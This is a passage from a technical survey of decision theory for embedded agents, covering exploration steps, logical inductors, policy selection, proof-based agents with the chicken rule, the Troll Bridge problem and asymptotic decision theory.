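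On this view, an exploration step is a good experiment. Choosing at random breaks the correlation between the action and the forecast, just as random assignment in a medical trial breaks the correlation between the treatment and the patient's earlier health, so the step measures the effect of the action itself. The agent that averages 104.05 does well because its forecast is favourable, and it still gives up 5 in almost every round.

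This defence works best for an agent that cares only about the current round. Traders learn from the agent's past outputs, so its output in one round can influence the price in the next. An agent that cares about later rounds may therefore have an ordinary causal reason to output 5. The same is true of an agent that can commit to a policy before the predictor makes its forecast. The two sides still disagree about an agent that cares only about the current round and faces a forecast that is already fixed.

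*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether causal reasoning can be made to support the policy that is best to choose in advance. It models predictors as "dependants", whose policies are a function of the agent's policy.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) raises a related difficulty for bandit theory, where the usual aim is to minimise regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of what other actions would have earned. In one version of Newcomb's Problem, an agent that takes a certain action with probability p has an expected reward of

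1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

This rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. But minimising regret would require the policy with the lowest reward, because that policy also lowers the value of the actions the agent does not take. The paper acknowledges that decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's Problem, but considers it undesirable for a standard of rationality to require the policy with the lowest reward.

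### Trials that the predictor can foresee

If the agent should earn the 104.05, the predictor must be able to foresee its trials. Suppose the agent outputs 5 every hundredth round and the market learns this schedule. On those rounds, the price of "the agent outputs 5" is close to a dollar and the agent earns about 105. It earns about 10 on the others, so its record now correctly favours 5.

But its conditional estimates need not reflect that record, because an enforcing trader can safely bet against 5 on the other 99 rounds, as with any schedule the market has learned. The estimates are reliable only if the agent's own market can't predict the trials, but the trials show the effect of a habit only if the predictor can predict them. In Garrabrant's game, the predictor uses that same market, so no trial can meet both conditions.

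A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described exploration as cutting every logical link it can between the agent and whatever predicts it. This helps an agent trying to evade Death, but it harms an agent whose partner in a prisoner's dilemma would cooperate if they could foresee the agent cooperating.

Predictable trials of single actions would also teach the agent the wrong lesson in many games. If an opponent who isn't an imitator can see that the agent is about to cooperate, it may defect, and the agent would then learn that cooperating is a bad idea. *Predictable Exploration* therefore suggests trying out policies rather than single actions, because a policy can make the agent's action depend on what it expects of the opponent.

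Its example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the opponent cooperating. If it adds five percentage points, then with the payoffs above, an opponent who understands this does best to cooperate 95% of the time, which makes NicerBot always cooperate. The opponent averages 3.05 and NicerBot 2.85, whereas each would get 1 if both defected. An agent that predictably tried being NicerBot could discover that it earns more than mutual defection and adopt the policy.

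However, an agent that uses a logical inductor and ordinary exploration steps will defect against NicerBot, for the same reason that it defects against the imitator. NicerBot then cooperates about 5% of the time and averages 0.95, while the defector gets 1.15. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect, to teach NicerBot to adopt an even more generous policy. NicerBot loses little in either case, because it hardly ever cooperates with a player it expects to defect.

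### Letting an earlier market choose

The agent can use an older market, so that the predictor can predict a trial but the agent's market cannot. *Predictable Exploration* sketches this idea, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) develops it. On day n, the agent first looks at prices from a much earlier day f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, an agent on day one million would use the prices of day 20.

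The early prices give an expected utility for each policy on a list. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, except on exploration steps, when it picks one at random. Each policy is a program that reads the prices of day n and outputs an action, so the agent can still use everything the market has learned since day f(n). The early market cannot predict the exploration steps, which keeps its estimates reliable. A predictor that has run the market for longer can predict them, and it responds to the policy the agent has actually picked.

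The list of policies has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grew too fast, the early market's estimates of most policies would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated.

#### Agent Simulates Predictor

The method's main test is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, and the extra power appears to hurt it. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits the problem to Drescher, with a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent can work out the prediction before choosing, so it knows whether the closed box contains the $1 million. In either case, it earns $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty.

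In abramdemski's version, the agent can run the market to day n, but the predictor can run it only to some earlier day g(n). If f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor can repeat the calculation the agent uses to pick its policy. The early market's prices don't yet reflect the forecast, so they can come to associate the policy of taking one box with a full box and the policy of taking both with an empty one. The agent then picks the one-box policy and gets the million. If f(n) is too large, the early prices already reflect the forecast, and the original problem returns.

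The method can also exploit a crude predictor. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box. The best policy is then to take both boxes unpredictably, just under 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to the average payoff.

#### A letter that arrives with bad news

Choosing early also helps against a predictor that foresees every trial. In XOR Blackmail, a disaster that would cost the agent 100 has a small probability, say 1%. A blackmailer who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding 50 if either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay, but not both.

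When the agent gets a letter and pays, there is no disaster and it loses 50. When it gets a letter and refuses, there is a disaster and it loses 100. Paying therefore looks better in its trials, although it doesn't prevent disasters. An agent that always pays gets a letter in the 99% of rounds without a disaster and loses 50.5 per round on average. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only before a disaster and loses 1 per round on average. If the early market picks the policy without information about the letter, it picks refusing, which has the smaller average loss.

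#### The price of deciding early

The drawback is that the agent has worse beliefs when it picks its policy. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a follow-up by the same writer, points out that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early prices. If a market needed 100 days to become sensible, an agent that used base-2 logarithms would have to wait until about day 10³⁰ to benefit. A faster-growing f would shorten the wait, but the early market's prices would then reflect more of the facts that the agent needs to ignore when it picks its policy.

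The original post offers no principled way to choose f and calls the method a "dirty hack". In a comment, Martín Soto argued that there can be no general solution, because an agent would have to think about information before it could know whether to ignore it, unless it happened to start with the right beliefs. Soto concluded that people have to consider which choices work well in the world they face.

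*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also concludes that an agent can evaluate counterfactuals by going back to a time when it didn't yet know what it would do. This is similar to substituting one agent for another and seeing how the result changes, which someone outside the decision problem can do but the agent can't. Each earlier time gives a somewhat different answer to what would happen if the agent acted differently, and none is uniquely correct.

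The method doesn't specify how several such agents should deal with one another. Each would like to commit first so that the others have to adapt, but it also needs to know how they will respond. The follow-up describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Policy selection also fails on Troll Bridge, a problem in which the environment reacts to the exploration step itself. No choice of f that keeps growing will help there.

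## Agents that reason by proof, and the Troll Bridge problem

The Troll Bridge problem comes from research on agents that choose by proof. Such an agent knows its own program and the program that describes its environment, and it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, my utility is u". It then takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. It uses no probabilities and needs no record of past actions. A proof can cover an action the agent has never taken, so trials seem unnecessary. But some proofs about an action are valid only because the agent never takes it, and an agent that relies on them can avoid a good action forever.

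Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes such an agent precisely. (In UDT, or updateless decision theory, an agent picks a policy without first taking its observations into account.) The agent can read its own code and that of its environment. It can also use an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given sentence has a proof in Peano arithmetic. No real computer could do this for every sentence, but the oracle lets the theory ignore how long a proof search takes.

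### How a valid proof can mislead

If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take the ten-dollar note, it also proves "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 0", because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. This is a spurious proof, valid only because the agent does not take the action. Löb's theorem shows that such a proof can be the agent's only reason for avoiding the ten dollars.

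By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", and add "φ is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system proves that φ has no proof in Peano arithmetic. This is equivalent to proving that adding "φ is false" leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves φ.

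*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this leads an agent to take 5 instead of 10. For each action, the agent asks its oracle about the possible utilities one at a time and records the first one that has a proof. Suppose it starts with utility 5 for taking 5, and with utility 0 for taking 10. Peano arithmetic can then support the following argument.

1. "If the agent takes 5, its utility is 5" has a proof, so the agent records 5 for that action.
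2. Suppose "the agent takes 5" has a proof.
3. Then "the agent does not take 10" has a proof, because the agent takes only one note.
4. Then "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 0" has a proof, because its "if" part is provably false.
5. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for taking 10.
6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.

Lines 2 to 6 prove that if "the agent takes 5" has a proof, then the agent takes 5. By Löb's theorem, "the agent takes 5" has a proof. Assuming Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, the agent takes 5.

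The agent has made no logical mistake, and the sentence in line 4 is true. But line 5 depends on the order of the search. If the agent tried the value 10 first when evaluating the ten-dollar note, it would find a proof immediately and take the note. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside. A malicious helper gives it a valid but spurious proof that some action is best. The agent checks the proof, finds no error and takes the action. Like the enforcing trader, the helper is never exposed, because the agent doesn't take the action that would reveal the deception.

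### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. This is known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev's agent applies the rule before looking for any utilities.

The rule breaks the argument above at line 3. If "the agent does not take 10" had a proof, the agent would immediately take 10. A proof that the agent takes 5 would therefore no longer lead it to take 5, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

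The protection is general. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved both "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 10" and "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 0". These imply that the agent does not take 10. The agent would then take 10, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, it proves only the correct utility for each action. Slepnev uses this argument to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's Problem. The environment's program runs the agent's program to determine both the contents of the closed box and the agent's choice, so the forecast always matches the choice.

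Under the chicken rule, an agent takes any action it proves it won't take. As long as the logic is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so it never has to take an action because of the rule. An exploring agent, by contrast, has to use a share of its rounds for exploration to get its protection.

The agent can also get this protection from the order of its search. If it checks the highest possible utility first for every action, it assigns that utility to any action it provably won't take. It then takes such an action, which again contradicts the proof that it won't. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, no other search order guarantees the best action in every problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes such an agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome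 it is considering.

Soares and Fallenstein also show that the protection fails when the same procedure evaluates a different program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and the outputs "high", "medium" and "low" earn 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "medium", it earns 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "medium" as the best output. This recommendation doesn't affect what the program outputs, so it doesn't contradict the proof. A statistician faces the same difficulty when evaluating an action that the behaviour policy never takes.

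Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that it might, since the agent could see that removing the rule would leave it unable to reason about its alternatives.

### The troll under the bridge

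Abram Demski presents the problem in his essay *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it gets across safely, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll blows it up and the agent gets −10.

For an agent that reasons by proof, the troll tests whether Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the agent's proof that it should cross would be worthless. Hardly anyone expects Peano arithmetic to be inconsistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. But the agent can't prove this, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

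The agent looks first for a proof that an action earns 10, then for a proof that an action earns 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds neither, it does not cross. Searching for the best outcome first gives it the same protection as the chicken rule. In the argument below, B stands for "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose B has a proof.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
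3. From the agent's code, it crosses only if "if the agent crosses, its utility is 10" has a proof, or the same sentence with 0.
4. That sentence and B can both be true only if the agent does not cross, so "the agent does not cross" has a proof.
5. Then "if the agent crosses, its utility is 10" certainly has a proof, because its "if" part is provably false. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, and that an agent with this code would therefore cross. So "the agent crosses" has a proof too.
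6. Peano arithmetic proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
7. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility is −10.

Given line 1, lines 2 to 7 show B, the statement that if the agent crosses, its utility is −10. So Peano arithmetic proves "if B has a proof, then B is true". By Löb's theorem, it proves B.

The agent can therefore prove that crossing earns −10 and that not crossing earns 0. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent cannot prove that either action earns more than 0, so it does not cross.

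Demski's version of the proof skips line 5, which commenters on the essay supplied. Another commenter pointed out that Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The proof above avoids this problem by the order in which it makes its assumptions.

Demski accepts the refusal, since an agent that acts only on proof can't be expected to cross a bridge it can't prove safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it has proved that the bridge would explode.

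*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the trouble to the step corresponding to line 3. It uses a simpler problem without a troll, in which one action earns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other always earns 5. In both problems, the argument starts from the action and infers that the agent's search must have found a certain proof. The search causes the action, so this reasoning goes from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but it doesn't describe what would happen if the agent acted differently. In an ordinary causal diagram, we would cut the links between the action and its causes and follow only its effects. The essay argues from this example that logic has no good equivalent yet.

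### An agent that could weigh the risk

An agent with probabilities should be able to do better, because it doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. If the bridge explodes with probability p and an explosion costs L, crossing is worth

10(1 − p) − Lp.

For L = 10, this is positive whenever p is below one half.

Demski considers an agent that gives probability zero to every sentence that logic can refute. Its program is:

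```
if P(cross) = 0:                               cross
else if P(not cross) = 0:                      do not cross
else if E[U | cross] > E[U | not cross]:       cross
otherwise:                                     do not cross
```

The first two lines adapt the chicken rule to probabilities, so the agent never has to condition on an action of probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line.

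Suppose B has a proof and the agent crosses. Because B has a proof, the agent gives probability zero to crossing with any utility other than −10. So E[U | cross], if defined, is −10, which is less than the 0 for not crossing. The third line therefore can't have made the agent cross, so the first line must have, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that B is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, B has a proof, so the agent expects −10 from crossing and doesn't cross.

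The size of the loss makes no difference. If the agent stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion, the same argument would make it certain of losing that millionth, and it would still refuse to cross. With a loss that small, it should cross according to the formula even if the probability of an explosion were 99.9999%. The agent refuses even if it thinks its logic is very unlikely to be inconsistent, because it believes that it would cross only if its logic were inconsistent.

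Demski considers this an outright mistake, unlike the refusal of the agent that needs proof. The mistake doesn't seem to depend on the details of the program. For example, if the agent crossed when the two expectations were equal, the same argument would defeat it with a troll that also punished crossing after a tie.

### From the chicken rule to exploration

Demski argues that exploration, such as occasionally crossing the bridge to learn whether it is safe, is closely related to the chicken rule and so is exposed to the same attack. Exploration and the chicken rule are the two ends of a chain of four rules.

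| Rule | The agent takes an action if | What the rule preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule | it proves that it will not take the action | Proofs about the action that don't depend on the agent avoiding it |
| Zero-probability rule | its probability for the action is zero | A defined conditional expectation |
| Threshold rule | its probability for the action is below ε | Actual trials, at times the agent can't predict |
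| Epsilon-exploration | an outside source of randomness selects the action | Actual trials, at random times |

The first two rules are equivalent if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the sentences it can disprove. The threshold rule, which Garrabrant's exploring programs use, also covers very small probabilities, because conditional estimates are unreliable there too. Epsilon-exploration replaces the agent's uncertainty about itself with an outside source of randomness.

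The first two rules, the chicken rule and the zero-probability rule, only keep open the possibility that the agent will take the action, and a consistent agent never has to act on them. That possibility is enough for an agent that works out the results of its actions by logic, but an agent that learns from experience has to take the action, as it does under the last two rules.

#### The exploring agent

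The troll objects if the agent crosses for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, so it objects to crossing as exploration. In Demski's version for an exploring agent, the agent occasionally tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses on one of these exploration rounds, or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The proof is nearly the same. If B has a proof and the agent crosses, either it is exploring or its logic is inconsistent. The bridge explodes in both cases, so Löb's theorem still applies.

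Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds and so crosses by coin toss in 1% of them. Its average utility is −0.1 if it refuses to cross in all other rounds, and would be 9.7 if it crossed in all of them. The agent can't learn this from its exploratory crossings, because every one of them ends in an explosion. As in Garrabrant's game with the outputs 5 and 10, taking an action to explore has a different result from taking it deliberately. Here, the agent also has a proof that agrees with the misleading results.

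#### The logical inductor that stops crossing

Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor also ends up refusing to cross. It may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 in almost every round and apparently learning that crossing is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops. The essay omits the proof of this claim, which Demski describes as a little more complicated than the one for the probabilistic agent.

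If the claim is right, the agent would find it hard to recover once it stops choosing to cross. It would then cross only on exploration steps, so contracts on crossing would settle only when the bridge explodes, and all the new evidence would support not crossing.

A full proof would have to account for timing, because a logical inductor's price for a provable sentence is guaranteed to approach a dollar only eventually. Even if there were a proof that crossing loses 10 from day 1,000 onwards, the price might not reflect this until day 5,000. In between, the agent might cross deliberately and earn 10, which would make the supposedly proven sentence false. Applying Löb's theorem requires showing that a proof about all days from a certain day onwards makes the agent refuse to cross from that same day.

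Eisenstat's remedy for the 5-and-10 problem is to give probability one to every proved sentence. Doing so would help close this gap, but in the Troll Bridge problem it would make the agent accept the Löbian proof.

### Proofs the agent has to find

The agents discussed so far either have an oracle or know every consequence of their axioms. One commenter on Demski's essay doubted that the argument works for agents with limited time. If "B has a proof" means that a proof exists, the agent may not have found it and may cross anyway. If it means that the agent can find a proof, the agent's system proves only finitely many sentences, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply to it.

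Demski replied that a limited proof searcher can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, and cited a paper by Critch for the details. Such a proof requires further assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* works this out for its simpler problem, in which the agent takes the risky action only if it finds a proof of length at most n that the action earns 10. The argument that the action earns 0 still works, and its length grows only as the logarithm of n. There is also a proof that the action earns 10, because one can run the agent, see that it doesn't take the action, and conclude anything about what happens if it does. But this proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take the action.

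Troll Bridge is a counterexample to a conjecture by Garrabrant about how to recognise genuine counterfactuals. Suppose "if the agent does this, it earns 0" has a much shorter proof than "if the agent does this, it does not earn 0". According to the conjecture, the agent really would earn 0. In Troll Bridge, the shorter proof gives the answer that seems wrong. The result also makes it plausible that an agent could cross safely for a long time and then stop, because a short proof search may miss the Löbian proof, but a search that gets longer every day should eventually find it.

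#### Stopping before the proof

Another commenter proposed that the agent could think "I'm generally reasonable, so I'll probably be fine" and then stop thinking about the bridge. Demski objected that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. Policy selection has the same difficulty when choosing how early a market to consult. If the agent wrongly concluded that a line of thought was dangerous, it would also never follow that line far enough to discover the mistake.

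#### Doubting the proof

The agent might also avoid the problem if it never treated a proof as completely certain. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* noted that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "φ has a proof" with "φ has probability at least 95%". One reason is that any consequence of two provable sentences is also provable, but a consequence of two sentences that each have a probability of 95% can have a probability of only 90%.

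*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) mentions a similar observation by Stuart Armstrong. The paper studies when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem creates serious obstacles here for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, but Armstrong noted that these obstacles do not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

Neither observation helps the probabilistic agent at the bridge. The argument against crossing uses ordinary provability, and the agent gives probability one to whatever it has proved. To reject the argument, it would have to doubt a proof it had checked and found correct.

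### Whether refusing is a mistake

One commenter briefly defended the agent that needs proof. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will explode, and it is better not to cross. Demski agreed that this reasoning is not obviously unsound, but did not think it was obviously sound either.

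Demski compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by first moving the queen into danger. The player thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. So the player expects to bungle them after making this move, and decides against it. The player's mistake is to treat the move as evidence of their own incompetence instead of working out what it leads to.

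The commenter replied that such an inference can be sensible, because a player whose skill varies from day to day has reason to avoid moves that look attractive mainly on bad days. Demski agreed, but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after it, and the player expects this only because the move looks bad.

The reasoning of the agent that needs proof may not be circular in this way. It knows in advance that it can't prove the bridge safe, so it has an independent reason to think it would cross only if its logic had failed. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Demski therefore considers the probabilistic version the stronger case against this way of reasoning.

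Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against such objections, but says those defences don't work for Troll Bridge.

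Another commenter suggested, and Demski agreed, that the agent's conclusion would be correct for an observer who knows the agent's code. An observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. On this view, −10 is a correct conditional expectation, but the agent needs a counterfactual estimate to decide whether to cross.

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory disagree. They think the agent is perfectly reasonable to believe that its choice controls whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the agent's code links the two. Demski considers this the crux of the dispute over the proof-based version. Someone who accepts that kind of control has no grounds for calling the agent's reasoning a mistake.

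A commenter noted that the proof fails if the last line of the agent's code makes it cross, instead of not crossing, when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that an agent's good sense should not depend on such an arbitrary choice, and that a troll could also punish an agent for crossing by default. The agent would then no longer seem to control the consistency of arithmetic, but it would still reject crossing because of a circular argument. Demski had not checked the proof for this variant in detail.

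### Whether the troll is fair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair, so it doesn't count against exploration steps. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and the troll attacks exactly when the agent runs one. Similar trolls could defeat most methods for bandit problems. If a method adds a bonus for what a trial might teach, the troll can attack whenever the bonus for crossing is large. A person might fail too if the troll attacked whenever they felt like trying something unusual.

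The essay suggests Thompson sampling as one exception because it has no separate exploration step for a troll to attack. A commenter objected that the agent still picks the hypothesis it acts on at random. The essay's author accepted that a modified troll could attack whenever crossing is not the action the agent ranks highest.

Suppose a Thompson sampler gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that crossing earns 10 and 90% to the hypothesis that it earns −10. Crossing has an expected utility of −8, so the agent ranks it below staying. The agent still crosses in about one round in ten, when it draws the favourable hypothesis. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent becomes more certain of the unfavourable hypothesis. If the probabilities were reversed, crossing would rank highest, the troll would leave the bridge intact, and the agent's first crossing would confirm that the bridge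 was safe. So Thompson sampling doesn't protect the agent from this troll, but the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

The same is true of an ordinary reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses deliberately, earns 10 and keeps crossing. If the estimate is too low, it crosses only to explore and is punished every time. Demski does not count this as a real case of Troll Bridge, because the learner reacts reasonably, like someone who stops putting their hand in a fire after being burned every time.

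Demski also considers a troll that punishes every crossing unless the agent already has a record of successful ones. No learner could build such a record, so all of them would fail whatever they believed at first. But again, they would be responding sensibly to what happened to them. By contrast, the agent that finds the Löbian proof becomes certain that crossing is bad whatever it believed before, and even if all its past crossings went well.

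The charge of unfairness best fits the exploring version, where the troll punishes trials that actually take place. In the probabilistic version without exploration, the troll attacks only if the agent crosses after giving crossing a probability of zero, which never happens if the agent's logic is consistent. Such an agent could cross safely every day if it ignored the proof. A possible reply from *Musings on Exploration* is that the chicken rule is an implicit exploration step, so the troll still targets the feature that lets the agent evaluate its alternatives.

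Demski doesn't expect such trolls to be common and uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. An agent needs the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge the rule makes another misleading proof possible. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. The alternatives are to find a completely different way of rejecting spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals, or to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to it.

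## Learning counterfactuals instead of forcing trials

An agent could evaluate an action it never takes if it could use the actions it does take to learn a model of how actions produce results. Pedestrians rely on such a model when they cross an unfamiliar street.

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two characters to explain why this is hard for an agent that is part of its environment. Alexei plays a video game from the outside. To him the game is a function from inputs to rewards, so he can ask what it returns for any input. Emmy has no such function. She lives inside the world she wants to influence, and her action is another fact about that world.

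In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to give Emmy a function by proof search and with a causal diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's algorithm, so changing that node changes what every copy of the agent does. If two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, the diagram shows that both will cooperate or both will defect, which favours cooperation.

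But whoever draws the diagram has to recognise the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language, and know how a change in its output would affect algorithms that only partly resemble it. A deterministic program can only output what it does output, so for it to output anything else, some law of logic would have to fail. Soares and Fallenstein don't know which law, and aren't sure the question is meaningful. Still, people can sensibly describe how encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check was also quick to solve. That description would seem just as good after somebody proved that P does not equal NP.

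Other researchers have tried to have the agent learn its counterfactual estimates, without first settling how to define them.

### Giving traders the action as an input

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen modifies a logical inductor so that each day its traders receive an action the agent might take and can place different orders for different actions. The market computes a separate set of prices for each action. The agent uses each set to calculate the expected utility of that action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

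The method takes the action as an input instead of conditioning on it, so it never divides by the action's probability. It produces an estimate for outputting 10 even if the agent is certain to output 5.

To calculate each trader's wealth, the market replays earlier days, giving the trader the action the agent actually took on each day. The resulting profits and losses determine how much influence the trader has today. The orders it would have placed for other actions don't affect its wealth. The guarantee against exploitation likewise covers only the prices computed for the actions the agent took.

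Suppose one trader always expects a utility of one tenth of the output, while another, the pessimist, expects 0.5 for an output of 5 and nothing for an output of 10. As long as the agent outputs 5, both make the same profits. If the pessimist started much richer, it controls the prices for 10, and the agent keeps outputting 5. The pessimist is an enforcing trader that doesn't need a void contract, because its orders for 10 never count. Benson-Tilsen considered the scheme a natural baseline but expected this kind of failure, writing that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

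Trying more actions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent can output any whole number from 1 to 10 and has tried seven of them, but not 10. A trader who expects one tenth of every output has a good record, but so does a trader who expects one tenth of every output except 10, for which it expects nothing. The market favours the simpler rule only if its trader started with more money. So the agent can generalise correctly to an untried action only if the initial distribution of wealth favours the right generalisation.

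### Learning the decision problem as a function

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) tries to give the agent a function like Alexei's. This function, called an embedder, takes a strategy and returns the utility that would result if that strategy took the agent's place. It may use random numbers, so its output can vary between runs. For the agent that outputs 5 or 10, the correct embedder returns 0.5 for "output 5" and 1 for "output 10".

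The agent has a finite list of strategies, a finite list of embedders and a logical inductor that learns each round's utility before the next round. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. For each embedder F, it finds the strategy with the highest expected utility when inserted into F.
2. It inserts a description of itself into F and compares the expected result with the utility it expects in reality. It keeps F only if |E_n[F(agent)] − E_n[U_n]| < δ_n, where δ_n is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero.
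3. Among the embedders it keeps, it picks the one whose best strategy promises the highest utility, and it copies that strategy.

The check in step 2 is called the reality filter. The table shows how it treats three possible embedders for the 5-and-10 problem.

| Embedder | Utility of outputting 5 | Utility of outputting 10 | Passes while the agent outputs 5 | Passes while the agent outputs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
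| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0 | yes | no |
| Wishful | 1 | 0 | no | no |

Suppose the agent has always output 5. The correct and pessimistic embedders both pass the filter, but the correct one predicts that the agent can get 1, and the pessimistic one predicts only 0.5. The agent therefore picks the correct embedder and outputs 10. If it had begun with the wishful embedder, it would have output 5 expecting to get 1, gotten 0.5, and discarded that embedder.

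The enforcing trader can't prevent this. "The correct embedder returns 1 for output 10" is a claim about a program that anyone can run, so bets on it settle whatever the agent does. A trader that held the claim's price near zero would lose money every day. Because the bets settle whatever the agent does, the agent doesn't need an exploration step either.

But the agent can settle on 10 only if the correct embedder is on its list. If the list held only the pessimistic and wishful embedders, the agent would discard the wishful one and output 5 forever. The reality filter tests an embedder only on the actions the agent takes, so it can't detect that the pessimistic embedder is wrong about 10.

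ADT's optimism also leads it to try things, which can be harmful if the list is infinite. For example, a button might always give an electric shock, but for every number n, the list has an embedder on which the button gives n shocks and then a reward of 1 on every later press. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still an embedder on which the next press gives a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. One commenter suggested penalising more complex embedders, as a bandit algorithm for infinitely many options might.

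#### Newcomb's Problem and hidden information

ADT was attractive because it solves Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent can work out the predictor's forecast. An embedder for this problem can insert a strategy into both the agent's choice and that forecast. "Always take one box" then earns a million dollars and "always take both" earns a thousand. An agent that learns this embedder takes one box, although every exploration step under the basic decision rule would show that taking both earns more.

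Inserting a different strategy doesn't help if the agent already has information that it would do better to ignore. Garrabrant gives an example with a bit b that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows b when it chooses between 5 and 10, but the predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor forecasts that it would have taken 5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take 5 when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. But an agent that sees a 0 knows it won't get the large reward, so it takes 10. An agent that sees a 1 wants the large reward but can no longer control what it would have done had b been 0.

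ADT fails in a similar thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. It might succeed if it picked its strategy with little computing power and carried it out with more, much like an agent that chooses its policy from an earlier market. There is no standard way to decide how much less power to use for choosing the strategy.

### Two agents that play chicken

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* tests ADT on chicken, a game where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 if they crash. Both drivers use ADT and consider three embedders.

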